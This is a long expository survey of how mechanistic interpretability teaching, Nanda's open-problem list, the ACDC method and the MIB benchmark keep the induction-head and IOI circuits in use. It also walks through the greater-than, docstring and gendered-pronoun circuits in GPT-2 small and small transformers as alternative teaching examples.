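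The course closest to ARENA's approach is at Northeastern University (2026). It puts doctoral students from other fields in teams with computer scientists to study how language models represent concepts from those fields. IOI is the main case study in the materials for the circuits week (Northeastern University, *Week 8*). The other two are binding, which links an attribute such as "tall" to the right person, and concept induction, which copies meanings instead of exact tokens. Students then look for a circuit that handles puns, for which there is no published diagram, and discuss whether it is as localised as the IOI circuit.

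The IOI example is familiar, but teaching materials can still get it wrong. The Northeastern notes say that earlier heads steer the name movers by changing the name movers' keys, but Wang and colleagues traced this effect to the name movers' queries. The notes also suggest that induction would predict "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", because "John" followed the first "Mary", but the word after the first "Mary" is actually "and".

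A separate seminar, Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), assigns the induction heads paper in a session on finding mechanisms. Its circuits session assigns one paper that tests whether circuits meet the claims made for them and another on whether circuits stay the same as models train and grow. That session does not include the IOI paper.

UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group, mentions neither circuit. Its circuits week uses "Zoom In", the 2020 paper on image classifiers, and later weeks cover activation patching and causal scrubbing as general methods. In *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) lists the induction heads paper among five key references for a lecture in which students trace computations through models with up to two layers.

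Shorter introductions tend to use both circuits. *Unit 6* of BlueDot Impact's online course includes both papers and points students to ARENA. In a recorded guest lecture from the interpretability company Goodfire (2025), researcher Jack Merullo presents induction heads as a classic example of a mechanism that recurs across models, then looks for such mechanisms in the IOI circuit.

| Course | Induction heads | IOI | How the course uses them |
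|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, summer 2026 | Yes | Yes | Coding exercises |
| BlueDot Impact | Yes | Yes | Readings |
| Goodfire, guest lecture | Yes | Yes | Examples of recurring mechanisms |
| Northeastern University, circuits week | Yes | Yes | IOI as the main case study |
| Northeastern University, separate seminar | Yes | No | One reading |
| Minneker, single lecture | Yes | No | Key reference |
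| UC Berkeley, reading group | No | No | – |

The table suggests that induction heads are closer to a universal reference than IOI is, though the sample is not representative and a "yes" can mean anything from one reading to several hours of coding. IOI's position looks strongest where students learn to carry out a circuit analysis themselves, as they do in ARENA.

How a course uses examples depends heavily on the purpose of the lesson, as two other universities show. The University of Chicago assigns the IOI paper for a lecture on attention, alongside a 2019 study of what attention heads do in an older language model. The circuit is there to show what attention does, and students don't have to reproduce it. Stanford (2026) organises the early weeks of its course by method, moving from input attribution to probes, causal methods and steering. A course arranged this way can illustrate each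 method with whatever example suits it best.

Some teachers avoid well-known circuits altogether. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, inspired by a similar series by McDougall, people work out how a small model performs a task such as counting the distinct symbols in a list or finding the largest number. Each puzzle comes with a starter notebook and a trained model, so beginners get some of the practical help that made IOI easy to teach, but with a new task each month.

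## How problem lists and benchmarks kept the two circuits in use

Students who first learned about induction heads and indirect object identification (IOI) in a course tended to return to them for two reasons. Nanda published a list of research problems for beginners, many of them about these circuits. Researchers who wanted to automate the search for circuits also needed cases with a known answer, and IOI was one of the few available.

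### A list of problems for newcomers

In December 2022 Nanda began publishing a list of 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability, written mainly for people new to the field. The list had nine categories, each with its own post. He advised readers who felt overwhelmed to pick a paper that excited them and go to the section that built on it.

For the post on circuits in real language models, that paper was the IOI paper. Nanda counted "maybe three" well-understood circuits published for language models and wanted at least 20. He thought the field had already learned a lot from IOI, for example that models have backup heads and reuse induction heads for other purposes. He told readers who wanted to study a new behaviour to copy his exploratory notebook, which analyses IOI, and run it on their own prompts.

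The post contains 38 problems, if one includes an unnumbered extension and counts both of the problems that share a number.

| Group | Problems | Extend IOI | About induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Computer code | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Extensions to the IOI paper | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Confusing things about models | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Larger models | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **38** | **11** | **5** |

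Of the 38 problems, 16 (42%) are tied to one of the two circuits. A looser count of 18 (47%) includes a problem about translation heads, which Olsson and colleagues treated as a kind of induction head, and one about numbered lists, which Nanda suspected involved induction.

The difficulty ratings favour IOI even more. Nanda graded problems from A, which a beginner might finish in a few days to two weeks, to D, which was ambitious and only roughly sketched. Five problems in this post have an A rating. Two of them invite readers to find a behaviour of their own, and the other three all extend IOI:

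- Does the same circuit arise in five retrained copies of GPT-2 small?
- Do the earlier heads in the circuit have backups too?
- How does a duplicate-token head look for copies of the current token without simply matching that token with itself?

A beginner who wanted a short, specific problem from this post therefore had to choose one about IOI. Nanda noted that a beginner could copy Redwood's code almost exactly for the first of the three.

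This probably reflects how research problems arise more than any wish to promote IOI. A finished analysis leaves open questions that its authors can list, whereas nobody could write equally specific questions about a behaviour that had not yet been studied. Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the IOI paper, contributed many of the problems in that group.

At least 17 problems in the other categories also mention IOI by name. Some already use it as a test. One is to find an automatic way to detect the heads in the IOI circuit, and another involves checking a new technique for studying heads on induction circuits first and then on IOI.

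### Which problems people took up

Jay Bailey made a public tracking sheet for the list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. People could use the sheet to record finished work or say what they were working on. Only 12 of its 339 rows have an entry, and five of those are from one person.

Three of the 38 problems about real models have entries in the sheet: continuing common sequences, choosing pronouns, and looking for a general pattern behind backup heads. The backup heads entry, dated July 2023, is the only one about IOI. Taken at face value, the sheet suggests that the list led hardly anyone to work on the IOI circuit.

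The sheet clearly misses a lot, though. People had to leave a comment and wait for approval, and it seems to omit several published papers that address listed problems. McDougall and colleagues' work on copy suppression bears on two more of them. García-Carrasco and colleagues analysed acronyms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* compared the original GPT-2 small with five retrained copies.

These papers don't show that the list caused the work either. Nanda mentions in his post that Conmy, who co-wrote the copy suppression paper, was already studying backup heads. The list certainly brought IOI to beginners' attention, but it is unknown how many of them worked on the circuit because of it.

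### From research topic to practice material

In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the list calling it fairly out of date, and he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He noted, for example, that it lacked sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a larger number of features that are meant to be easier to interpret.

A 2025 review of the field, also titled *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has Nanda and Conmy among its many authors. It cites the IOI paper mainly as an example of how people find circuits and as the source of the usual tests for them, including faithfulness and completeness. It does not call for more extensions of IOI. It also mentions induction as a case where researchers had described how they repeatedly revised and tested an explanation.

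The review criticizes this way of working. Researchers first define a task in human terms and then look for the part of the model that performs it, although the model may not divide its work that way. They usually split the model into attention heads and layers, even though one head can do several unrelated things. The review suggests learning from the model itself how to divide both its tasks and its components.

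It also discusses which models researchers should study in depth, as biologists do with fruit flies. A good choice would be open, cheap to run and representative of other models, with public training data and several copies trained from different random starting points. GPT-2 meets only some of these criteria. Even a better choice could mislead researchers if methods that work on it fail in settings that matter for safety.

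Nanda's guide for newcomers, last updated in September 2025, separates what beginners should learn from what they should research. He describes finding circuits by intervening on heads and layers as one of the field's past fads, and gives the IOI paper as his example. He still thinks this work is worth learning about and that activation patching is useful. But he says that once researchers had found the important heads, they had no obvious next step, because each head did several things and they lacked the tools to analyze them further. He thinks just identifying another circuit is no longer enough for a paper.

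Both circuits nevertheless remain in the training he recommends. He calls the first three parts of ARENA's introduction to interpretability essential, and that introduction teaches induction heads. He also recommends ARENA's exercises on activation patching, which use IOI. For practice in linear algebra, he suggests giving a language model the 2021 paper that introduced induction heads and asking it to write exercises.

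After at most a month, beginners are supposed to move on to small projects of one to five days. None of the seven starter projects he suggests is about either circuit. They include finding the direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request, and working out the secret word that someone has trained a model to hide.

The guide also shows how quickly such advice goes out of date. In July 2024 the old list lacked sparse autoencoders, and 14 months later Nanda described small improvements to them as a fad that was nearly over. He later explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to tasks on current models where it could measure whether its methods helped. Exercises on the two circuits can survive such changes because they teach techniques that people still use.

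### ACDC and the need for a known answer

Finding the IOI circuit by hand took many rounds of patching, so an obvious next step was to automate them. But when a program outputs a circuit for an unexplored task, its designers can't tell whether the circuit is right, so they need to test the program on a task whose circuit is already known.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Conmy and four colleagues, introduced a program called ACDC. The user supplies prompts that show a behaviour, matching prompts that don't, and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC starts at the output with every connection in place and works backwards. At each step, it replaces what one connection carries with the value from the matching prompt. It removes the connection $e$ for good if

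$$D(M \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(M \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $M$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the circuit so far, and $D$ is the average KL divergence between their predictions. A higher threshold removes more connections and leaves a smaller circuit.

The team used six tasks. Earlier papers had described circuits in language models for IOI, the greater-than task and the docstring task. Two more tasks came from tiny models compiled from known programs, one of which reverses a list. The sixth was induction. The team had no complete induction circuit from earlier work to compare against, so they judged their results with measures that don't require one.

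For the other five, they treated the earlier circuits as "canonical" and scored ACDC on every connection. At each threshold, they compared the share of canonical connections it found with the share of other connections it wrongly included. Plain accuracy would have been useless because circuits are so sparse that a program could reject every connection and still be right about nearly all of them.

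ACDC did well on the circuits people had found by hand. For the greater-than task, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68, and these connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit. In the team's example for IOI, every head that ACDC kept belonged to the published circuit, though that doesn't mean it found all 26 heads in that circuit. Across thresholds, ACDC beat two older methods on IOI, greater-than and list reversal.

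ACDC's results depended heavily on the set-up. It did worse on IOI when set to preserve the logit difference instead of the full set of predictions. On the two compiled models, whose correct circuits were known, it did poorly when it replaced activations with those from other prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. A low score can therefore come from an unsuitable ablation method as well as from a bad search.

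The answer keys were also not very independent of the people using them. Conmy had worked on the IOI paper, and Stefan Heimersheim, another team member, had co-written the docstring analysis. This is unsurprising in a small field, and the people who found the circuits were well placed to turn them into a test.

### IOI in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Papers on later methods often tested them on only one or two tasks and models, which made the methods hard to compare. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared test with public leaderboards. They chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied both extensively. They added multiple-choice questions about object colours and a set of school science questions because researchers had not studied these extensively. They also warned that working on the same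 tasks can produce methods that improve only on those tasks.

The benchmark has 40,000 IOI sentences. A private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public sentences, so a method can't do well just by fitting the public examples. Four of the benchmark's five models are ordinary language models, and the table gives the share of questions each answers correctly.

| Model | IOI | Colour questions | Addition | Easier science questions |
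|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

IOI is the only task in the benchmark that GPT-2 small can do. Looking for the circuit behind a task that a model fails has little point, so if the benchmark is to include GPT-2 small, the field's most familiar model, it needs IOI or something equally easy. Induction would have been easy enough, but it isn't one of the tasks. Benchmarks have therefore done more to keep IOI in use than to keep induction heads in use.

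To score a method, Mueller and colleagues have it produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. For each circuit $C$ they calculate

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. Their main score is the average distance from 1 across sizes:

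$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the connections. Zero is the best score, and a method whose circuits always recovered 90% of the logit difference would score 0.1. Circuits with less than a tenth of the connections cover only a tenth of the range of $k$, so the score is a poor measure of circuits as sparse as the ones people find by hand.

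The fifth model has a known IOI circuit, which the researchers built into it during training. On this model, they could measure how well each method ranks the true connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
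| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, integrated over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Attribution patching, integrated over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch from gradients, which is much faster than running each patch. The two integrated versions improve the estimate by taking several steps. A learned mask is trained to switch off as many connections as it can while preserving the model's behaviour. The dashes mark tests that would have taken too much time or memory.

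On GPT-2 small, all five methods score 0.02 or 0.03, so the most familiar case can no longer separate them. The same task on Qwen-2.5 gives scores from 0.01 to 0.49. Patching each connection has the best score on GPT-2 small, but it ranks connections worse than chance on the model with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples. The method also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together.

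A second part of the benchmark relies more directly on the published IOI circuit. It tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular piece of information, which for IOI means the position and token signals in the S-inhibition heads. The baseline tests use the four heads that Wang and colleagues identified. When each head could carry only one signal, the best split assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the token to 8.10. Methods that looked for directions within the heads reduced the error from 2.26 to 1.93 for position and from 2.67 to 2.19 for the token.

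This part of the benchmark also leaves out every prompt that the model gets wrong. It therefore can't test explanations of GPT-2 small's mistakes.

Other researchers soon took up the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition built on it, where three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The entrants made notable gains, partly by combining several methods. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) also cites the benchmark. Anyone who wants to read or extend this work has a practical reason to know IOI, though nobody seems to have measured whether that affects what beginners choose to learn.

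### Whether a circuit found by hand is the right answer

If a program disagrees with a published circuit, either could be wrong. The IOI circuit rests partly on the researchers' judgement, and Zhang and colleagues later found parts of the mechanism that it omits. Scoring programs by their agreement with the published circuit would have penalized one that found those parts first.

Conmy's team recognised this and called its own metrics imperfect. It also measured how well each circuit preserved the model's predictions, which doesn't require knowing the correct circuit in advance. Mueller and colleagues based their scores for ordinary models entirely on behaviour, so a program can score well even if its circuit shares no heads with the one Wang and colleagues found.

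Behavioural scores have problems too, and IOI illustrates one. Removing a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so a circuit without it can score higher than the full model. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, one that rewards circuits for performing the task well and another, CMD, that also penalises them for outperforming the full model.

Dependence on the choice of prompts is harder to avoid. The benchmark fixes the altered version of each sentence so that every method is tested the same way. Methods that used the same altered sentences to find their circuits scored better than methods that used averages, as Mueller and colleagues expected. Part of that advantage comes from searching under the same conditions as the test.

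Researchers can be most certain which connections in a circuit matter when they build the circuit into a model themselves. They can either compile a program directly into the weights or train a model until its parts follow a chosen algorithm, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes. But the algorithms are fairly simple, and a designed circuit may be tidier than one a model develops from ordinary text. A method's success on such a model is therefore good evidence that it can find a clean circuit, but weaker evidence that it will work on GPT-2 small.

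Mueller and colleagues chose IOI again for their fifth model in the benchmark, even though this approach lets researchers choose which algorithm to build in.

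## The greater-than, docstring and gendered-pronoun circuits as alternatives

Researchers kept returning to IOI because of benchmarks and problem lists, but from 2023 a course could have used other examples. Researchers had found circuits for three more tasks: completing a span of years with a later year, predicting the next argument name in a Python docstring, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Teachers have mostly left these as further reading. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, for instance, goes through three works, including the IOI paper, but mentions the greater-than paper only by name, along with several others.

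All three circuits came out of researcher training that already used induction heads and IOI. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) analysed the year task. Hanna and Liu worked on it in REMIX, Redwood's winter programme, and Variengien had co-written the IOI paper. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) did the work for *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* under Nanda's supervision in MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. Nanda had trained the model they studied, and his list of open problems inspired how they chose the task. Mathwin and Corlouer (2023) wrote up the pronoun circuit in *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small* at a weekend hackathon that Nanda helped to host.

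The alternatives are not independent of the standard pair, because most of the people who could analyse a third circuit had learned how from induction heads and indirect object identification, which already had notebooks and exercises.

### How GPT-2 small picks a later year

Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small correctly continues with a number above 32. The probabilities it assigns to end years jump just after the start year, stay high for 15 to 20 years and then fall, perhaps because events such as wars and pilgrimages rarely last longer.

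No single continuation is right, so students can't use a logit difference between two candidates. Hanna and colleagues instead added up the probabilities of all the later years and subtracted those of all the others:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

Here $YY$ is the last two digits of the start year, and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit answer $y$. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. If it gave all its probability to two-digit years, about 91% would be on valid ones. A model that always answered "99" would score higher, so the researchers also compared the probabilities of the years just before and just after the start year. On average, the later year got 6 percentage points more.

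Preparing the prompts takes some care because GPT-2's tokenizer turns common years into single tokens. In ordinary text, "1700" is always one token, so training doesn't teach GPT-2 to predict "00" after "17". Hanna and colleagues dropped all single-token start years, then dropped the first and last remaining year of each century so that every prompt would have at least one right and one wrong answer. That left 768 of the 900 years from 1000 to 1899. Students will have trouble using twentieth-century dates in this exercise because the tokenizer doesn't split them.

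The researchers traced the circuit back from the logits by path patching, as in the IOI work. Their altered prompts end the start year in "01", so a component that normally favours years after 1732 instead favours years after 1701, and invalid answers become more likely. MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. Only attention heads can bring "32" to the last position, and patching the paths into the MLP layers revealed six more heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. At the end of the prompt, the circuit's heads attend to "32", and multiplying their outputs by the unembedding matrix shows that they favour "32" over every other token.

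Someone who has studied induction could have guessed part of this circuit. The prompt contains "17", "32" and then "17" again, which is the "A B ... A" pattern, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 are two of the induction heads in the IOI circuit. By themselves, these heads would make the model answer "32", which is one year too early. The MLP layers have to use the information about 32 to make numbers above it more likely.

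The same multiplication shows that MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, while layer 11 does so for only about the first 50 of those years. Layer 8 works mainly through the later layers and does not make the comparison itself. Patching its direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its paths through the other MLP layers lowered it by 39%. Layer 10 depends more on its direct path, with a drop of 56% when that path was patched and 16% when the paths through other MLP layers were.

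To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues ran the model on the "01" prompts and supplied the real start year only along the circuit's paths. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they reversed the setup, with "01" on the circuit's paths and the real year everywhere else, the difference fell to −36.6%. The first test is quite demanding because the rest of the model receives information that favours wrong answers, but it doesn't cover how the seven heads find the start year, since they receive normal input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a similar result for a reconstruction with 262 connections, which scored 72% on a sample of prompts where the model scored 84%.

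### How neurons share a comparison

Neither standard circuit explains anything inside an MLP layer. Layer 10 has 3,072 neurons. Neuron $n$ adds a fixed vector $w_n$ to the residual stream, scaled by an activation $a_n$ that depends on the start year. Leaving aside GPT-2's final rescaling, the neurons' direct contribution to the logits is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{3072} a_n(YY)\; w_n W_U$$

The activation scales $w_n W_U$, but can't change how much it boosts one year relative to another. The right answer depends on the start year, so no single neuron can compute greater-than.

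Several neurons together can make the comparison. Suppose one favours years after 30 and activates for start years above 20, while another favours years after 60 and activates for start years above 50. A start year of 25 activates only the first, so the model favours everything after 30. A start year of 55 activates both, so the model favours years after 60 most strongly. Adding more neurons makes the steps finer. In the real layer 10, Hanna and colleagues could patch most neurons with almost no effect, and the ten most important ones together produced a rough version of the comparison.

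The researchers could not say conclusively how the MLP layers arrive at those activations. In the residual stream that enters these layers, the start years lie in numerical order along a curve. Removing the directions that show this order changed little, though a student who saw only a plot of the curve would probably have concluded that the model uses the order to compare years. Erasing all the start-year information that a linear method could find in the heads' outputs only lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%.

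Researchers can also use the circuit to make predictions about new prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a range of prices. On a list of rising dates it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one more MLP layer and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

GPT-2 small also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still favours years above 32, and patching traces the mistake to the same components. The model also doesn't use the circuit for the prompt "1732 is smaller than 17", where it would give a good answer, but relies on other components and repeats "32". Students can see from these cases that the mechanism responds to certain kinds of text and is not a general understanding of "greater than". Hanna and colleagues place it somewhere between memorisation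 and generalisation.

The greater-than circuit is the strongest of the three alternatives as a lesson. It uses the same model and patching method as IOI, with fewer heads, and it makes students deal with MLP layers and an answer spread over dozens of tokens. The main obstacle is that the public code uses rust-circuit, a library from Redwood, so someone would have to rewrite it for a course based on TransformerLens.

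### A second look with transcoders

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes the same task using a newer method, the cross-layer transcoder. This is a separate network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Goodfire's transcoder for GPT-2 small has 589,824 features and a token accuracy of 59%, so it is only an approximate copy.

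The team took one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and found the features with the most influence on the ten likeliest answers. It then ran those features on about 100 other start years. Several did promote larger numbers, but not in the way the neurons had:

- One promotes years above about 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would support "62" even after 1790.
- Another responds only to start years from 6 to 14 and promotes answers between about 10 and 30.
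- A third responds only to 11.
- A fourth, the fourteenth most influential of 137, promotes *small* numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task.

Other features respond to patterns that have little to do with size. One promotes even answers after odd start years. In ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of five.

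In the 2023 analysis, broad neurons together produce the comparison. Goodfire's features seem more like special cases, each covering a small range of years. This is only weak evidence that the MLP layers work as a lookup table, a possibility Hanna and colleagues had left open. Limiting a transcoder to a few features at a time favors narrow ones, and Goodfire selected its features on a single prompt, then picked the clearest by hand. It also found that some features behave differently in its analysis than in ordinary text, for reasons it couldn't explain.

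The disagreement is useful for teaching because students can compare two descriptions of the same behaviour in the same model and ask how much of each comes from the method. Students rarely face that question in IOI exercises because the attention head is the unit of analysis throughout.

### Docstrings and a head with two jobs

Heimersheim and Janiak studied a four-layer model with no MLP layers, trained on English and Python. They searched code for predictions where this model did much better than a similar three-layer one, and the clearest case was docstrings. For example, a function might take the arguments "files, obj, state, size, shape, option". If its docstring describes "state" on one line and "size" on the next, and a third line begins with ":param", the next word should be "shape".

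A model could get this right by finding the argument that follows "size" in the definition, counting lines, or ruling out the names that have already appeared twice. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that their model uses at least the first two methods. To isolate the first, they added extra arguments to the definition so that the other methods would give the wrong answer. Accuracy fell from about 75% to 56%.

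The circuit has two branches that meet in the last layer:

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies a record of "size" to the comma after it. Head 2.0 then copies that record from the comma to "shape", so the stream at "shape" shows that "size" came shortly before.
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 acts as an induction head. The previous "param" came just before "size", so from the final "param" the head attends to "size" and brings back a record of it. It probably relies on head 0.2, which supplies the usual record of the previous token.
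3. At the final "param", heads 3.0 and 3.6 match the record of "size" there with the one at "shape". They attend to "shape" and copy it.

The docstring circuit has one induction step inside another. The first finds "size", and the second finds what came after "size" in the function definition. A class that has just learned the two-head induction circuit could work out most of the diagram by itself.

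Surprisingly, head 1.4 does two different jobs. Heimersheim and Janiak tested it on short strings that began and ended with the same token. When that token was "param", the head attended like an induction head. When it was a comma, the head attended to the last few tokens, and for most other words it did almost nothing. The current token doesn't fully determine the head's behaviour, because an equals sign earlier in the string could make it act like an induction head at a comma too. Students therefore see one head change its behaviour within a single prompt, whereas the IOI exercise shows them one head label in two circuits.

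Another head gives the circuit a sense of position in an unexpected way. Both "state" and "size" follow a "param" in the docstring, so something must make head 1.4 prefer the later one. Swapping the two words' position embeddings hardly affected its choice, but swapping the attention patterns of head 0.4 did. Head 0.4 gives roughly the same score to every token it can see. With $i$ tokens visible, each gets a weight of about

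$$\frac{e^{s}}{i\,e^{s}} = \frac{1}{i}$$

where $s$ is the common score. The weight shrinks as the text goes on, which gives later heads a rough sense of position, much as in the acronym circuit.

### How much of the docstring task the circuit explains

When Heimersheim and Janiak patched all the heads outside the eight-head circuit, it reached 42% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. They described this as recovering up to half of the model's performance, though the share depends on the comparison. The circuit recovers 64% of the full model's improvement over chance. But removing two unhelpful heads raised the full model's accuracy to 72%, and the circuit recovers only 45% of that model's improvement over chance. With three more heads, the circuit reached 58%, slightly above the unmodified model.

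That test checked which heads matter but not how they connect. The researchers had no software to test the connections they drew, but Conmy's team later tested them. The team measured the logit of the right name minus that of the strongest wrong one, so a negative average means a wrong name usually had a higher logit.

| What stays intact | Connections | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 |
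| Eight heads, with every connection between them | 464 | −0.62 |
| Connections in the original diagram | 37 | −1.6 |
| Connections from an automatic search | 98 | 0.32 |

The diagram therefore leaves out connections that the model needs. The automatic search found a better circuit than people had, but it treated each head as a single unit at all positions, so it could not have discovered the two roles that people found for head 1.4.

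The docstring circuit is easy to teach because the model is tiny and a Colab notebook with every plot is available. The choice of task is also a cautionary example. Heimersheim and Janiak chose it because a four-layer attention-only model could do it and a three-layer one couldn't, yet the circuit needs only three attention heads in sequence, and three-layer models with MLP layers can also do the task. The circuit works well as an extension of the induction exercise, but it would broaden a course less than the greater-than circuit would, because it ultimately only copies a token already in the prompt.

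### How GPT-2 small chooses "he" or "she"

Mathwin and Corlouer used rhetorical questions such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small continues with "he". Their comparison prompts began "That person is", which does not indicate gender. They found the circuit with ACDC, the automatic search program, and tools from Nanda's IOI notebook.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a run on their 100 prompts and describes three steps:

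1. At the name, head 0.4 and the first MLP layer process "Dave", and further MLP layers, especially 3 and 5, add to the result.
2. At "is", heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend back to the name and bring the information forward. MLP layer 7 then processes it there.
3. At the end of the prompt, heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and raise the right pronoun. The last two MLP layers have the largest direct effect on the answer.

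The model apparently stores a summary of the preceding text at "is", even though the word has no gender, and heads near the output read that summary instead of the name. Someone looking only for the words that matter to a human reader would probably miss this.

Mathwin and Corlouer's circuit achieved 65% of the full model's performance using 5% of its combinations of head and position. One judge at the hackathon thought the 5% figure made the circuit look more selective than it was, since most words in the sentence don't affect the answer anyway. The judge would also have used a name of the other gender in the comparison prompts. Changing "Dave" to "That person" removes the name as well as the gender, so the search picks up components that find a name or recognise that a pronoun is due, along with those that supply the gender. IOI researchers had to solve a similar problem when they chose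 their reference prompts.

The results also depended heavily on ACDC's threshold, and one circuit outperformed the full model. The title fairly describes the circuit as preliminary. The report placed first among the hackathon's mechanistic interpretability entries, but the work was done in one weekend.

Nanda's list of open problems, which began to appear the month before, includes a problem about choosing pronouns. A link to the pronoun study is plausible, but neither the study's abstract nor its submission page mentions the list. Mathwin's work on IOI is better documented and includes a hackathon entry on IOI in Battlestar, one of the retrained copies of GPT-2 small that Nanda's list suggests to beginners.

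### What a lesson on gender would add

In the induction, IOI and docstring tasks, the answer is in the prompt and the model has to find it. In the gendered-pronoun task, "he" doesn't appear in the sentence about Dave, so the model has to rely on an association from its training text. The exercise is therefore partly about what the model learned, and students can't complete it by following attention from one copy of a word to another.

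The pronoun task also makes students think about what "correct" means. John is the wrong answer in an IOI sentence by the rules of English. But a name doesn't determine anyone's pronoun, and the experiment counts "he" as correct for Dave because most people would expect it. If an occupation replaces the name, the same experiment measures bias. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on circuit discovery, tests its method on IOI and on a task of this kind. Its prompts begin "The nurse said that", with other occupations in place of "nurse", and the altered versions replace the occupation with "man" or "woman". A course could use that contrast directly.

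Researchers were studying gendered pronouns in GPT-2 before either standard circuit was described. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) measured how much gender bias each attention head carries from an occupation to a pronoun. The heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers, and in GPT-2 small, mostly the same heads stood out across different sets of sentences. Being early was not enough to make this work a standard example. It ranked components, whereas the IOI paper described a full path from the names to the answer, which is easier to turn into a sequence of exercises.

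Studying gender also gives students a reason to modify a circuit after finding it. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of locating the components behind gender bias in GPT-2 small, including automated circuit discovery, and then fine-tuned those components to reduce the bias. The IOI circuit has no comparable use, since nobody needs GPT-2 to be better or worse at identifying indirect objects.

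A teacher using the gendered-pronoun circuit would have to avoid implying that editing a few heads in a small model shows that anyone can remove bias from a large one. The circuit that links "Dave" with "he" may differ from whatever links "nurse" with "she", and longer passages bring in more mechanisms. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied how language models track pronouns when several people in a text use different ones, a task at which the models largely fail. In several recent models they found three mechanisms operating together, spread across the layers: one binds pronouns to the people they belong to, another favours recent pronouns, and the third follows stereotypes.

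### IOI with two heads

A course could also keep the IOI task and change the model. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models from scratch on a simplified version of the task. Each sequence has a start marker, two names, one of those names again, a separator, and then the name that appeared only once. With six names, there are $6 \times 5 \times 2 = 60$ possible sequences. The residual stream holds eight numbers at each position, and the models have no MLP layers.

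With one head, a one-layer model narrowed the answer to the two names in the sequence but gave each a probability of about one half. With two heads in the same layer, it was right every time. The first head attends to the two opening names and adds both of them to the output. The second adds roughly the right name minus the wrong one. If $v_r$ and $v_w$ are the directions that favour the right and wrong names, the sum is

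$$(v_r + v_w) + (v_r - v_w) = 2v_r$$

and the wrong name cancels out. The real heads split the work less cleanly, since the second also contributes a little to the sum of the names.

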